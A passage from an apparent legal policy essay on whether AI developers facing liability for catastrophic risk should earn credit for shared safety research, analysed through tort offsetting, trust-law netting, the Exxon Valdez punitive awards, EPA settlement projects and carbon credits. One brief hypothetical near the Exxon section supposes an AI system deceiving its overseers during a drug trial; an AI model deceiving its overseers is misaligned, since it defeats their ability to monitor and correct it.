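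A limit on the safety credit would reduce the distortion but not remove it. If the developer could deduct at most $100 million, it would have no financial reason to eliminate the last $100 million of its own risk. That is better than ignoring the last $400 million, but the limit would also cut the developer's reward for sharing its research to a quarter.

### Objections and the near miss

*Offsetting Risks in Tort Law* (Shmueli, 2009) discusses the theoretical and practical difficulties of offsetting risks, and Porat answers several objections to it. The most obvious objection is that victims are undercompensated. In Porat's doctor example, a patient with a 5,000 injury receives only 1,000. Porat replies that private or social insurance should cover the rest, and that patients would benefit from cheaper and better medical care. This reply is weaker for the pedestrian, who does not pay the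 driver for a service and so gets no lower price in return for bearing the loss.

This objection is much weaker after a near miss. In Weil's drug trial, a $400 million credit would reduce each participant's punitive award from $20 million to $16 million but leave the $100,000 in compensation unchanged, so nobody would go uncompensated for an injury because the developer had helped someone else.

The objection could apply again if the near miss killed someone. Geistfeld, in *The principle of misalignment*, replies to Porat that courts have principled reasons to treat harm differently when deciding how careful someone should have been and when setting damages. An irreparable injury is the hardest case for Porat's view, because money cannot restore a life. A dead participant's family might reasonably see the punitive award as making up for some of what compensation leaves out. But Weil's formula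 bases that award on the risk to the public, so it would be a poor way to correct the value courts place on a death.

A deeper objection comes from corrective justice, the theory that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the wrongs they did to particular people. Ernest Weinrib, one of its leading defenders, describes what the defendant did and what the plaintiff suffered as "the active and passive poles of the same injustice", in a passage quoted in *Questioning the Idea of Correlativity*. On this view, the driver owes the pedestrian for the pedestrian's injury, and saving the passenger does not affect that debt. The article replies that justice to the parties also depends on how the defendant treated them before anyone knew who would be harmed. Porat and Posner call corrective justice too narrow, because the law often encourages people to help others by rewarding them. But Porat concedes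 that corrective justice may best explain why courts refuse to reduce damages in at least some of these cases.

In a near miss, a participant who wants the full $20 million cannot easily raise the corrective-justice objection that only her relationship with the developer matters, because almost all of that money reflects danger to other people. Under Weinrib's theory, she has a strong claim to the $100,000 and little claim to the rest, so the theory is more naturally an objection to the whole punitive award than to a deduction from it. A court that charges the developer for risks to strangers cannot refuse to consider the risks the developer removed from strangers merely because they are strangers.

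The underenforcement objection is stronger. Many injured people never sue, so making wrongdoers pay in full when someone does may correct for the missing lawsuits. If only one injured patient in five sued the doctor in Porat's example, an award of 5,000 would cost him an average of 1,000 per injury, which is what Porat wants him to pay. Reducing the award to 1,000 would cut that average to 200.

Catastrophic risk may be even harder to charge for consistently. Suppose a developer creates $1 billion of attributed risk, its shared research offsets $400 million of that, and its system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss. Under the version of Weil's formula that uses actual compensable harm, the developer expects to pay only $100 million, far less than its $600 million of net risk. It pays too little even without a credit, and a full credit would reduce its expected payment to $60 million.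 Porat's complaint that wrongdoers pay too much has more force under the version that uses expected compensable harm, because the developer then expects to pay the full $1 billion.

A court would also need reliable numbers. Porat suggests that legislatures give courts a menu of damages based on the injury, the risk that caused it and the size of the offsetting risks. This could work for common medical treatments if studies record how often each one injures patients. A menu for safety research would be much harder to write, because it would depend on how much the research reduced the risk of other companies' systems causing catastrophes. Compensating the plaintiff in full would not make that reduction easier to estimate.

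### What the careful alternative would have done

Porat's principle reduces a defendant's liability only for offsetting risks, which he defines as the risks the defendant would have created by taking the precautions it negligently failed to take. For the doctor, that means the risk from Treatment B. If the same doctor had also vaccinated a thousand children, the vaccinations would not reduce what he owed the patient, because he could have vaccinated them and still chosen the right treatment.

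To apply the principle to an AI developer, a court would first have to identify the precaution the developer should have taken. Suppose the developer should have waited six months before deploying its model, and it had also published a safety technique that competitors adopted. If it would have published the technique even while waiting, then waiting would have left the competitors' systems just as safe. The offsetting risk is therefore zero, and the developer should pay the full $1 billion.

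The principle would support a deduction if the missing precaution would itself have made other people less safe. Suppose the developer should have installed a filter to stop its model from finding weaknesses in software. Without the filter, attackers can use the model, which adds $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm. But the filter would also have stopped defenders from using the model to find and fix weaknesses, and their work removes $400 million of expected harm. Like the basket in Manchester, the filter would have protected some people while exposing others to danger, so Porat's principle would set the charge at $600 million.

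This reasoning requires a comparison with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care but, unlike section 920, does not require the benefit to go to the plaintiff. The test for a safety credit is therefore whether the precaution that the developer failed to take would have left the other risk higher, and most separately published research would fail that test.

A developer could try to pass by arguing that it had only fifty safety engineers, and that having them build a tool for the whole industry seemed more useful than having them work on its own model. It might add that if they had worked on its own safeguards instead, the $400 million of risk that the tool removed from competitors' systems would have remained. On this account, the safeguard and the shared tool were alternatives, like the two treatments, and the developer merely chose badly between them.

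This is the developer's best argument for fitting separate research into Porat's principle, but it depends on why the company could not do both. In *The Many Faces of Negligence*, Porat thinks the law should treat people who put their own interests ahead of others' differently from people who misjudge a conflict between the victim's interests and someone else's. The doctor in his example gained nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. A company that could have hired more engineers, or delayed a profitable release until they had finished both jobs, was protecting its own money or its lead over competitors.

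New Hampshire's supreme court allowed for the same distinction. Page said that due care might require the electric company to install a device that protected telephone users without endangering people in the street, if one existed. The plaintiff lost because she had not shown that there was a practical one. A plaintiff suing an AI developer might have an easier task, since she could show that the company could afford both the safeguard and the shared research.

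## A trustee's profit and loss within one course of conduct

A developer that published a safety paper separately from a dangerous model would have an easier case for credit if a court treated the two as one course of conduct. Since at least the eighteenth century, judges have had to decide when separate acts count together, because trustees who lose money often ask for credit for money they made elsewhere. A trustee manages property for someone else, the beneficiary, and commits a breach of trust by mishandling it, for instance by making an investment the trust does not allow.

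A trustee who causes a loss through one breach of trust generally cannot deduct a gain made through "another and distinct breach of trust". That wording is from section 213 of the American Law Institute's second restatement of trust law, as quoted in *Ramsey v. Boatmen's First Nat. Bank* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1996). If the two breaches are not distinct, the trustee owes only the net loss. Section 101 of the third restatement keeps the bar, with an exception where the misconduct amounts to a single breach. The Louisiana Legislature's *Balancing losses against gains* enacts the rule in almost the same words as section 213 but leaves judges to decide what "distinct" means.

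The rule can be harsh. In *Dimes v Scott*, an English case from the 1820s, the trustees should have moved the trust's money into government bonds. Instead, they left it in a high-interest loan and paid all the interest to the widow, at the expense of the people who would inherit after her. By the time they bought the bonds, the price had fallen, so the trust got more bonds than it would have if they had bought on time. The trustees still had to repay the excess interest, with no deduction for the gain on the bonds.

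### One policy and two building projects

The best-known exception is the Chancery Division's *Bartlett and Others v. Barclays Bank Trust Co. Ltd* (1980). The bank was the trustee of a family settlement that held 99.8 per cent of the shares in a property company. The directors decided to move into speculative development, and the bank did nothing to stop them. A project in Guildford made a profit, and the company put part of it into a second project near the Old Bailey in London. The second project depended on planning permission that the company could not get, and it lost a great deal of money.

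Justice Brightman held the bank liable for failing to intervene, but he let it set the Guildford profit against the London loss. To use invented figures, if Guildford had made £1 million and London had lost £4 million, the bank would have owed £3 million. He reasoned that the Guildford project came from the same policy as the London one and showed "the same folly", but that the gamble had paid off "by sheer luck". He thought it unjust to ignore what the bank had salvaged when working out "the cost of the shipwreck".

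The bank's wrong was its failure to control the directors throughout both projects. In the UK Supreme Court's *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd* (2025), Lord Briggs emphasised that this was a single continuing breach and noted that the bank had acted in good faith. Since 1980 some textbooks had turned Brightman's short passage into a general exception for gains and losses that come from the same policy, or are merely connected. Briggs thought this went too far. In his view, a connection only gives the court a reason to ask whether refusing the deduction would be clearly inequitable, and the defendant must prove that it would.

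Missouri's judges were just as cautious in *Ramsey*. Imogene Ramsey, aged 92 and with no financial training, was the beneficiary of a trust managed jointly by a bank and her son. Between 1975 and 1990, the son had the trust invest in twelve property partnerships he had organised, and it also lent him about $155,000 without security. The bank allowed all of this without discussing it with her. When she sued, the bank argued that all the losses came from its single policy of following her directions, so it should be allowed to deduct any gains from them.

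The Missouri Court of Appeals worked through seven factors from the commentary to section 213:

- whether the breaches concerned the same part of the trust's property
- whether they arose from successive dealings
- how much time passed between them
- whether the trustee presented accounts in between
- what the trustee did with the property in between
- whether the trustee intended to commit a breach
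- whether one policy produced them all

The judges treated the single policy as only one consideration. Seven of the partnerships and the loans involved different money at different times, so the bank could not deduct gains on one from losses on another. But the trust had bought the other five at the same time from another family trust, which the bank also managed. The judges allowed the bank to net the gains and losses on those five. The bank had made the other trust sell them because it considered them unacceptable investments.

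A developer could cite *Bartlett* to argue that one corporate strategy produced both its dangerous model and its safety research. Under *Ramsey*, however, a shared strategy would be one of seven factors, and several of the others would probably weigh against the developer. A company may train a model in one year and publish an unrelated paper in the next, using different staff and equipment.

A developer that relied on *Bartlett* would also have to make a damaging admission. The bank could count its profit because the policy that produced the profit was itself the breach. To get a similar deduction for its safety research, the company would have to say that it had run the whole research programme carelessly and that the paper was a lucky result of this carelessness. Other people injured by the programme could use the admission against the company.

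The developer could avoid the admission if its research was an attempt to repair the damage. In *Fletcher v Green* (1864), trustees had lent money on inadequate security. While they were recovering it, the proceeds went into government stock, which rose in value, and the court let them count the increase against the shortfall. Briggs explains that the gain came from a proper attempt to recover the original loss. Similarly, a developer might release a model that is good at finding flaws in software, then use it to fix the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. But if a reasonable person would have expected these repairs at the time of release, N already reflects them.

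### Why the trustee cannot use the gain

Lord Briggs found little explanation of the bar in the older cases but thought the reason was easy to see. Gains from a breach of trust generally belong to the beneficiary. A trustee who deducted them from what he owed would be paying the beneficiary with the beneficiary's own money.

The bar also discourages recklessness. Suppose a trustee makes £1 million for the trust through a forbidden investment. If he could set that gain against later losses, he could gamble away £1 million of the beneficiary's money and owe nothing. This reason applies easily to a developer, which without the bar could use credit it had already earned to cover extra risk from its next model.

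The ownership reason applies less well to a developer. A trustee has to hand over the gain anyway, whereas a company usually has no duty to give its research to the public. When it publishes a technique, it gives up something it could have sold or kept secret. Courts are also unusually strict with trustees because they have agreed to put someone else's interests first, and a developer has made no such agreement with the people it endangers. A court that borrowed the trust rule would therefore have some reason to apply it less strictly.

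### What the court imagines away

The main question in *Stevens* was whether a profit and its later loss should be counted together. Andrew Ruhan was a director of a company that owned hotels in London. He secretly bought three of them, using Anthony Stevens as a front, and made about £102 million when he resold them. The company had received full market value and would never have developed the hotels itself, so the sale cost it nothing. But Ruhan had abused his position as a director to make the profit, so the law treated the money as the company's from the moment he received it. He put about £95 million of it into his own ventures in Qatar, and none of that could be recovered. The company sued Stevens for dishonestly helping him.

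The Court of Appeal thought the company had lost nothing, because "a single and uninterrupted course of conduct" had briefly given it a right to the money and then taken it away. The UK Supreme Court disagreed by four to one and restored the trial judge's order that Stevens compensate the company.

Both sides asked what would have happened without the wrong, but they disagreed about what to leave out. Briggs left out only Ruhan's spending of the money, in which case the company would still have had it. Lord Burrows, dissenting, left out the whole scheme, so Ruhan would have made no profit and the company would have been exactly where it was at the time of the trial. Burrows thought it "wholly artificial" to separate the making of the profit from its loss, since the scheme had always been meant to keep the money from the company. Briggs replied that Ruhan could have bought a villa in France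 with the money, and the company would then have owned the villa.

A safety credit raises the same problem. Suppose again that a developer's model adds $1 billion of expected harm, and that the technique removing $400 million elsewhere came from the same research programme. If a court imagines that the developer had not released the model, the technique still exists, and the developer owes $1 billion. If the court imagines that the developer had never run the programme, neither the model nor the technique exists, and the developer owes $600 million. When the court decides which acts to group together, it therefore also decides what to compare them with.

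Briggs also objected that the wider comparison would reward Stevens for having been dishonest for longer. A person who had helped only to spend the money would have had no earlier dishonesty to point to. Burrows would have excused that person too, because he looked at Ruhan's scheme as a whole. A merely careless developer is less objectionable than Stevens, but it would benefit in a similar way if it could reduce what it owed by showing that the dangerous release was part of a larger dangerous programme.

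### One chimney or the whole plant

Pollution law shows how much can depend on the choice of unit. Under the US Clean Air Act, a company in an area with dirty air needed a demanding permit to build or modify a major "stationary source" of pollution. The Act did not make clear whether a source was one piece of equipment, such as a boiler with its chimney, or the whole plant. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat the whole plant as the source. The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the change, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984).

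Suppose a factory installs a boiler that emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and shuts down an old one that emitted the same amount. If each boiler is a source, the company has built a new source and needs the permit. If the whole factory is the source, its emissions have not changed and the company doesn't need the permit. People often called this approach the bubble because it treats the factory as if it sat under a dome with a single opening.

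The Court held that Congress had left the question open and that the agency's answer was reasonable. It did not decide that the plant was the better unit. In 2024 the Court abandoned the broader doctrine of agency deference that *Chevron* had come to stand for, but it left the Clean Air Act ruling in place.

The agency also had two advantages that a court considering a safety credit would lack. It compared tonnes of a pollutant from equipment on one site, and companies knew the definition before they built anything. A court would be comparing estimates of catastrophic risk, and it would be choosing the unit after a near miss, when both sides knew which choice would favour them. Legislators who wanted to allow safety credits could reduce the second problem by defining the unit in advance.

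### Three possible units for an AI developer

The narrowest plausible unit is the training and release of one model. This fits Weil's formula best, since N is the risk from the conduct the plaintiff is suing over. It would still allow credit for benefits that came from the release itself, such as a safety technique that outside researchers could discover only by studying that model.

A wider unit is the research programme, which covers the experiments, the models the company trained for them, and the papers. This unit would include the separately published technique. But it would also include the risk from experimental models that the company never released, since a model can do damage during testing or be stolen. It would also include any capability spillover, which is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from safety work.

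The widest unit is the whole firm. A court would then count its other products, its lobbying, its gifts of security tools to other companies, and the pressure its releases put on competitors to hurry. N normally leaves out that pressure, but a court that took the whole firm as its unit could hardly leave it out.

The following figures are invented, but they show how widening the unit can raise the bill even when it brings in more safety work.

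| Unit | Expected harm counted | Safety benefit counted | Net charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's training and release | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Research programme | $1.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Whole firm | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

Widening the unit from the model to the programme quadruples the benefit here, but the developer saves nothing, because its experiments and capability spillovers add another $300 million of harm. The whole firm is a much worse unit for this developer. A company with one modest product and an excellent safety team might do better under the wider units. A developer could not fairly count its safety research across the whole firm but its risk for only one model, which would be like measuring pollution reductions across a whole plant but new pollution at only one chimney.

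Firm-wide accounting would also create practical problems. Suppose three of a company's models cause near misses in different years. If the company deducts the same $400 million of research each time, it saves $1.2 billion. To prevent this, a court would have to track how much of the credit the company had already used and how much of the risk it had already paid for. Trustees present accounts periodically, which is one reason the Missouri judges asked whether there had been an accounting between the breaches. AI developers have no comparable account of the catastrophic risk they create.

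A firm's boundaries are also easier to move than a factory's. A developer could buy a small safety laboratory and claim its past research, or put a risky product into a separate company. Either transaction could change what the developer owed without making anyone safer. This is a good reason not to offset safety work against risk across the whole firm, even for a company that would benefit without manipulating its boundaries.

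### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The research programme is the most serious alternative to the single model, and the argument for it is that the best safety research requires building the most advanced systems. Anthropic has made this argument publicly for years. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that building such models for safety's sake could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

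The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes the company's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. It adds that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and influence policy and the rest of the industry.

The two versions support different units. If researchers need a large model to study, training the model and studying it plausibly belong together, but the research doesn't require the company to sell the model to the public. The broader version includes sales because they pay for the research, which is a much looser connection. Money from the Guildford project helped pay for the one in London, but Brightman also relied on the fact that the same bad policy had produced both. If funding were enough by itself, a company could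 connect any profitable product to any good cause it supported with the profits.

Critics can reply that much of the research does not need a frontier model, even as an object of study. In 2023, for example, Anthropic's researchers broke the internal activity of a tiny, one-layer language model into parts that people could understand. In 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Critics can argue that the basic discovery did not require a dangerous system, but Anthropic can respond that nobody would have known whether the method worked on a large model without trying it on one.

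Both are right about part of the work, so the whole programme is hard to defend as a single unit. The 2023 experiment could have been done at a university. The 2024 experiment needed a large model, but not one that was on sale. Other research, such as a study of how millions of people try to misuse a system, may depend on release. A developer charged for releasing a model would have a reasonable claim to net the benefits of such research, provided that it also counted the harm done by the misuse it was studying.

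A court could therefore sort the research project by project, much as the Missouri judges sorted Imogene Ramsey's partnerships.

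## Exxon's clean-up spending and the size of punitive damages

An AI developer can ask for leniency in a lawsuit because of its safety research, even if that research falls outside the conduct at issue. Punitive damages depend partly on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company that gives away its safety tools might argue that it behaved better than one that keeps them to itself. Between 1994 and 2008, Exxon made a similar argument about the money it had spent after an oil spill.

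On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had left the bridge two minutes before a turn that would have avoided the reef. Witnesses cited in the Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) testified that he had drunk at least five double vodkas before sailing. The trial judge, Holland, found in *In re the Exxon Valdez* (2004) that Exxon had known for about three years that Hazelwood had relapsed into alcoholism and had kept him in command.

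Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up. It also paid $303 million in voluntary settlements to fishermen, property owners and others, and $125 million in criminal fines and restitution. It agreed to pay the state and federal governments at least $900 million for environmental damage.

Because the governments had settled the environmental claims, jurors in the private lawsuit could punish Exxon only for the losses the spill had caused fishermen, Alaska Natives and landowners, not for polluting the Sound. In 1994 they awarded commercial fishermen $287 million in compensatory damages. After deliberating for about 22 days, they added $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon, roughly a year's profit, and $5,000 against Hazelwood.

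### Why the spending counted

Exxon appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alaska and other western states. Writing for the court in *In re the Exxon Valdez* (2001), Judge Kleinfeld held that $5 billion was too much and told Holland to set a lower figure. He thought Exxon had made its conduct less reprehensible by compensating victims promptly, and that courts should encourage companies to do so. He treated the cost of the clean-up mainly as a deterrent that Exxon had already felt.

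Kleinfeld used two household examples to explain how the expense of an accident deters carelessness. Someone painting window trim may not bother to mask the glass, because scraping off the paint afterwards is easier. But someone who spills a $5 bottle of ink on a $10,000 rug and ruins it will be very careful with ink afterwards, even if nobody punishes him. Exxon's tanker was carrying oil worth about $25.7 million, and the voyage cost the company more than $3.4 billion. Kleinfeld thought this expense alone would make a prudent shipper keep alcoholics away from its tankers, so a smaller punitive award would be enough.

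This reasoning gives little support for crediting a developer that shared its research before a near miss. Exxon had to pay for the clean-up because its tanker hit a reef, so the expense gave it a reason to be more careful with its tankers in future. A developer would have spent the same amount on research even if its system had never hurt anyone. The cost of repairing the harm from the near miss would count as a deterrent, though possibly a weak one. In Weil's drug trial example, the compensation is $10 million, while the expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion.

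Kleinfeld's wish to encourage good behaviour is more useful to a developer, since courts might want to encourage sharing too. But he was discussing defendants who promptly "ameliorate any harm they cause". Anthony Sebok, writing for FindLaw, said it was novel even to let later repairs affect how reprehensible the original act was. He also put "voluntary" in quotation marks when he described the clean-up. Holland wrote that Exxon had carried it out in keeping with its legal obligations, so the company was getting credit partly for obeying the law.

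### What Exxon could not deduct

In the 2001 appeal, Exxon argued that the clean-up, the fines and its other losses had already punished it so thoroughly that the Constitution barred punitive damages altogether. Kleinfeld admitted that the argument had some force as policy but found no law to support it.

Holland still thought the evidence justified $5 billion. He lowered the award to $4 billion in 2002 only because the appeals court required a reduction. After a new Supreme Court decision on punitive damages, the appeals court sent the case back again, and in 2004 he raised the award to $4.5 billion.

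Exxon accepted that the spill had caused about $513 million of harm to the plaintiffs, but then asked to deduct about $493 million in settlements and other payments it had made before judgment. That would have left $20.3 million of harm, and Exxon argued for a limit of $25 million on punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *In re the Exxon Valdez* (2006). The judges thought no company's board could reasonably expect to escape punishment by paying compensation early.

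The judges corrected an accounting error and set the harm at $504.1 million, without deducting the payments. Instead, they considered the payments and the clean-up when setting the ratio of punitive damages to harm. Holland's award was nearly nine times the harm, a ratio they considered suitable only for the worst intentional misconduct. They reduced the ratio to five to one, and the award to $2.5 billion, partly because Exxon had not spilled the oil on purpose and had acted promptly afterwards. The Ninth Circuit's amending order, *Baker v. Exxon Mobile Corp* (2007), deleted a paragraph of their reasoning about early payments but left the award unchanged.

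A developer that wants to subtract $400 million from its attributed risk is asking for the kind of deduction Exxon failed to get. Under the approach the judges took, the developer's research might persuade a court to punish it less severely but would not change the estimate of the risk. The developer also couldn't predict how much the research would reduce its punishment. The judges cut the award against Exxon by $2 billion without saying how much of the cut was for the clean-up and how much for the lack of intent.

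Judge Browning dissented and would have given no credit for the clean-up. He pointed out that Exxon had already benefited from it, because prompt action had limited the plaintiffs' losses. At a ratio of five to one, a company that prevents $100 million of losses saves $100 million in compensation and up to $500 million in punitive damages. A further credit would count the same benefit twice. A safety credit would do the same if it covered safeguards on the developer's own model. The jurors may also have counted the clean-up, since Holland had told them they could treat Exxon's remedial steps as a mitigating factor.

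Browning also worried that companies would take more risks if they knew they could reduce their punishment afterwards. The majority was more concerned about what happens inside a company after an accident, when some executives will want to fight every claim and others will want to accept responsibility. It wanted the second group to have an argument to give their board.

### The Supreme Court's figure

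In 2008 the Supreme Court reduced the award to $507.5 million. The case fell under maritime law, which federal judges had largely made, so the Court could limit the award without relying on the Constitution. The justices worried that punitive damages had become unpredictable. Studies of thousands of cases showed that the typical punitive award was smaller than the compensatory award. The Court therefore capped punitive damages at the amount of compensatory damages in maritime cases like this one, where the defendant was reckless but not exceptionally blameworthy.

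| Year | Decision-maker | Punitive damages | Harm to plaintiffs | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Jury | $5 billion | $287 million (its compensatory award) | 17 to 1 |
| 2002 | Holland | $4 billion | $507 million | 8 to 1 |
| 2004 | Holland | $4.5 billion | $513 million | 9 to 1 |
| 2006 | Ninth Circuit | $2.5 billion | $504 million | 5 to 1 |
| 2008 | Supreme Court | $507.5 million | $507.5 million | 1 to 1 |

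The final calculation did not count the clean-up separately. If Exxon had spent half as much on it and the plaintiffs' losses had somehow stayed the same, the limit would still have been $507.5 million. Exxon fared much better under a simple ratio than it had by arguing about its good behaviour.

### Constitutional limits and risk to strangers

Most punitive damages cases fall outside maritime law, so the constitutional limits matter more for AI developers. These limits come from the guarantee of due process, which entitles a defendant to fair notice of how severe a punishment might be.

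In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had repainted a damaged car and sold it as new. The buyer won $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's supreme court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court still found the award grossly excessive and gave judges three guideposts:

- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was
- how the punitive award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff
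- how the award compares with the civil or criminal penalties for similar misconduct

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) tightened the second guidepost. State Farm had refused to settle a claim against its customers, which exposed them to a judgment far above their coverage. The customers won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is substantial, the limit might be as low as one to one.

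These ratios are a serious problem for Weil's scheme. Each participant in his drug trial would receive $20 million in punitive damages for $100,000 of harm, a ratio of 200 to 1. A limit of 9 to 1 would reduce the punitive damages to $900,000 each, or $90 million for all hundred participants.

It would also make the safety credit worthless in that example, because the court would cut each award to $900,000 with or without a $400 million credit. The credit would save the developer money only if it brought the attributed risk below $90 million.

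A plaintiff might answer that judges can consider both potential and actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for only $19,000 of actual harm. Four years after the Ninth Circuit's first Exxon decision, a plaintiff could still argue that potential harm to other people counted in the ratio. The Supreme Court rejected most of that argument in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages from a tobacco company, which complained that the jury might have been punishing it for harming other smokers. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people who are not parties to the case, and that the potential harm in the ratio means potential harm to the plaintiff. A $1 trillion catastrophe, spread evenly over eight billion people, would cost each of them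 $125, which would barely change the ratio for a participant who had suffered $100,000 of harm.

The attributed risk in Weil's formula is almost entirely danger to people outside the lawsuit, so a court might see the whole charge as the punishment that *Philip Morris* forbids. A state legislature could not solve this problem by dropping the malice requirement, because state laws must also satisfy the Constitution. It might do better to create a civil penalty payable to the state, which can act for the public as one injured person cannot.

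The constitutional limits do not prevent a court from giving credit for benefits to strangers, because they protect defendants from awards that are too large, and a credit makes an award smaller. In Exxon's case, the Ninth Circuit gave the company credit for cleaning up public waters and beaches, although the jury could not punish it for polluting them. This is only a partial example, because the clean-up presumably helped the fishermen too.

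But a court would have trouble explaining a full credit. If it can't charge the developer in the drug trial for $2 billion of risk to strangers, it has no $2 billion charge to reduce by the $400 million of risk that the developer removed. Removing that risk could still affect how reprehensible the court finds the developer, because *Philip Morris* allows juries to consider danger to other people when they judge reprehensibility.

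To affect punitive damages, conduct also has to be connected to the case. Exxon argued that the judges should ignore the danger to its crew and their rescuers, who were not plaintiffs. The judges disagreed because keeping Hazelwood in command had both endangered those people and harmed the plaintiffs. They distinguished this from unrelated misconduct, which courts generally exclude under *State Farm* because a defendant should not be punished for being "an unsavory individual or business". It would be strange for a court that excludes a developer's unrelated misconduct to reduce its punishment for unrelated generosity.

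### Projects in return for a lower penalty

Environmental regulators have a more formal way to reduce penalties in return for good works. A company that has broken an environmental law can sometimes offer to fund a supplemental environmental project as part of a settlement. AGC's *EPA Revises Its Supplemental Environmental Project Policy* (2015) quotes the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of such a project, which is a beneficial project that the law does not require, usually undertaken in return for a lower penalty.

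EPA's *Supplemental Environmental Projects Policy 2015 Update* (2015) requires a "nexus", or connection, between the project and the violation. A project can usually meet this requirement by making similar violations less likely or by reducing the damage or danger the violation contributed to. A company that polluted a river could not earn a lower penalty by funding an art museum, even if the public liked the museum.

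The credit is usually limited to 80 cents off the penalty for each dollar the project costs, with exceptions for some especially good projects. Suppose a factory breaks its air pollution permit, faces a $1 million penalty, and offers to spend $500,000 on air filters for a nearby school. The penalty falls by at most $400,000, so the factory pays at least $600,000 to the government and $500,000 for the filters. That is at least $100,000 more than it would have paid without the project.

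This credit depends on what the project costs, whereas a safety credit would depend on how much risk the research removed. If a developer spent $5 million on a tool that removed $400 million of expected harm elsewhere, the environmental formula would reduce its bill by at most $4 million. With that formula, the court would not have to estimate risks at other companies, which is the hardest part of proving that safety research helped them. But the developer would get no extra credit if a cheap technique worked extremely well, and it might get a large credit for an expensive one that nobody used.

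Some projects have been quite close to shared safety work. *The Return of the Supplemental Environmental Project*, a law firm's note, lists lead removal in public housing, air filtration systems and a free online course on federal pesticide requirements. The course is the best precedent for an AI developer because it could help other companies avoid the kind of violation that led to the settlement. A developer could agree to build a tool that lets its competitors check for the flaw that caused its near miss.

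However, the government and the company agree before the project starts on what the company will build, what it will cost and how much the penalty will fall. A developer seeking credit for a paper it published two years before the near miss would be asking for something different, because it finished that work before any agreement.

The policy has also been unstable. Under the first Trump administration, the Justice Department barred its environmental lawyers from including these projects in settlements. One objection was that penalty money belongs in the Treasury, where Congress decides how to spend it. Hunton's *New Memo Doubles Down and Bolsters Justice Department Positions* (2021) describes a memo of 12 January 2021 that added legal arguments for the restrictions. The Biden administration withdrew the restrictions within weeks, but in February 2025 the second Trump administration restored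 a general ban on settlements that direct money to outside groups. A developer deciding whether to share its research could not count on a credit that each new administration might abolish.

### Repairs, good works and research

Companies may already get informal credit for good works that have nothing to do with their offence. The economist Harrison Hong and his co-authors found that, among firms penalised under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for bribing foreign officials, those with better scores for social responsibility tended to receive lighter penalties. Prosecutors may have assumed that a company with a good reputation had made an honest mistake. Companies with good scores may also have cooperated more, in ways that are hard to measure.

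If a reputation for good works did earn the leniency, that is both a precedent for safety credits and a reason to be cautious about them. Funding scholarships does not undo the harm of paying bribes, and a company that expects to need leniency can buy a good reputation in advance. A court that gave an AI developer vague credit for being responsible could be rewarding its public relations.

Exxon had a better claim because it was removing its own oil from the water. A developer could do the equivalent by paying the people its system injured, fixing the system, and recalling copies that others were still using. These steps might reduce its punishment under the Ninth Circuit's approach, but would not reduce the estimate of the risk it took when it deployed the system.

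Safety research for the whole field responds to the developer's wrong less directly than removing the oil responded to Exxon's spill, but more directly than funding scholarships would. It can reduce the same kind of danger that the developer created, which scholarships can't. But it doesn't repair what the developer did, and the companies that benefit may have had nothing to do with the near miss. Judging by Exxon's case and the environmental projects, the test is whether the work responds to the particular wrong, either by repairing the harm or by reducing the danger that the wrong revealed.

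Suppose a developer's system deceives its overseers during the drug trial. The developer works out why, publishes the cause, and gives its competitors a tool that detects the same fault in their systems. The developer would then have a good claim to some leniency. Its claim would be much weaker if it had instead published a paper on an unrelated problem, even if that paper prevented more harm.

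## Carbon credits and reductions that would have happened anyway

A company that funds an environmental project as part of a settlement gets credit for the money it spends, whereas a carbon credit is based on results. Each carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere, and the buyer can count that tonne against their own emissions. A safety credit would work in much the same way.

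To earn credits, the people running a project first forecast what emissions would be without it, which is called the baseline. They then measure emissions with the project in place and claim the difference as a reduction. An outside auditor checks the claim, a registry issues the credits, and a buyer uses them to cover emissions it has not cut. If the reduction never happened, nothing offsets the buyer's emissions.

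### The Kariba forest

The Kariba project in Zimbabwe sold credits for protecting a forest from being cleared. By October 2023, when the registry suspended the project, auditors had approved claims of about 42 million tonnes of emission reductions. According to Verra, the non-profit that runs the registry, 26.8 million of these had become credits that companies could buy and use, and another 10.1 million were awaiting issue. The remaining 5 million were in a buffer pool, a reserve against fires and other losses.

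Additionality is the requirement that a credited reduction would not have happened anyway. Protecting trees that nobody was going to cut down does not reduce emissions. The Kariba project's baseline relied on a forecast of how quickly forest would disappear in a separate reference area, but Verra later found that clearing there had been much slower than forecast. *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025) reports that Verra now admits it issued at least 15 million excess credits, and that buyers have already used millions of them.

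Permanence means that the reduction lasts. A fire can release carbon years after someone has bought the credit for storing it, so Kariba had to put some of its credits in the buffer pool.

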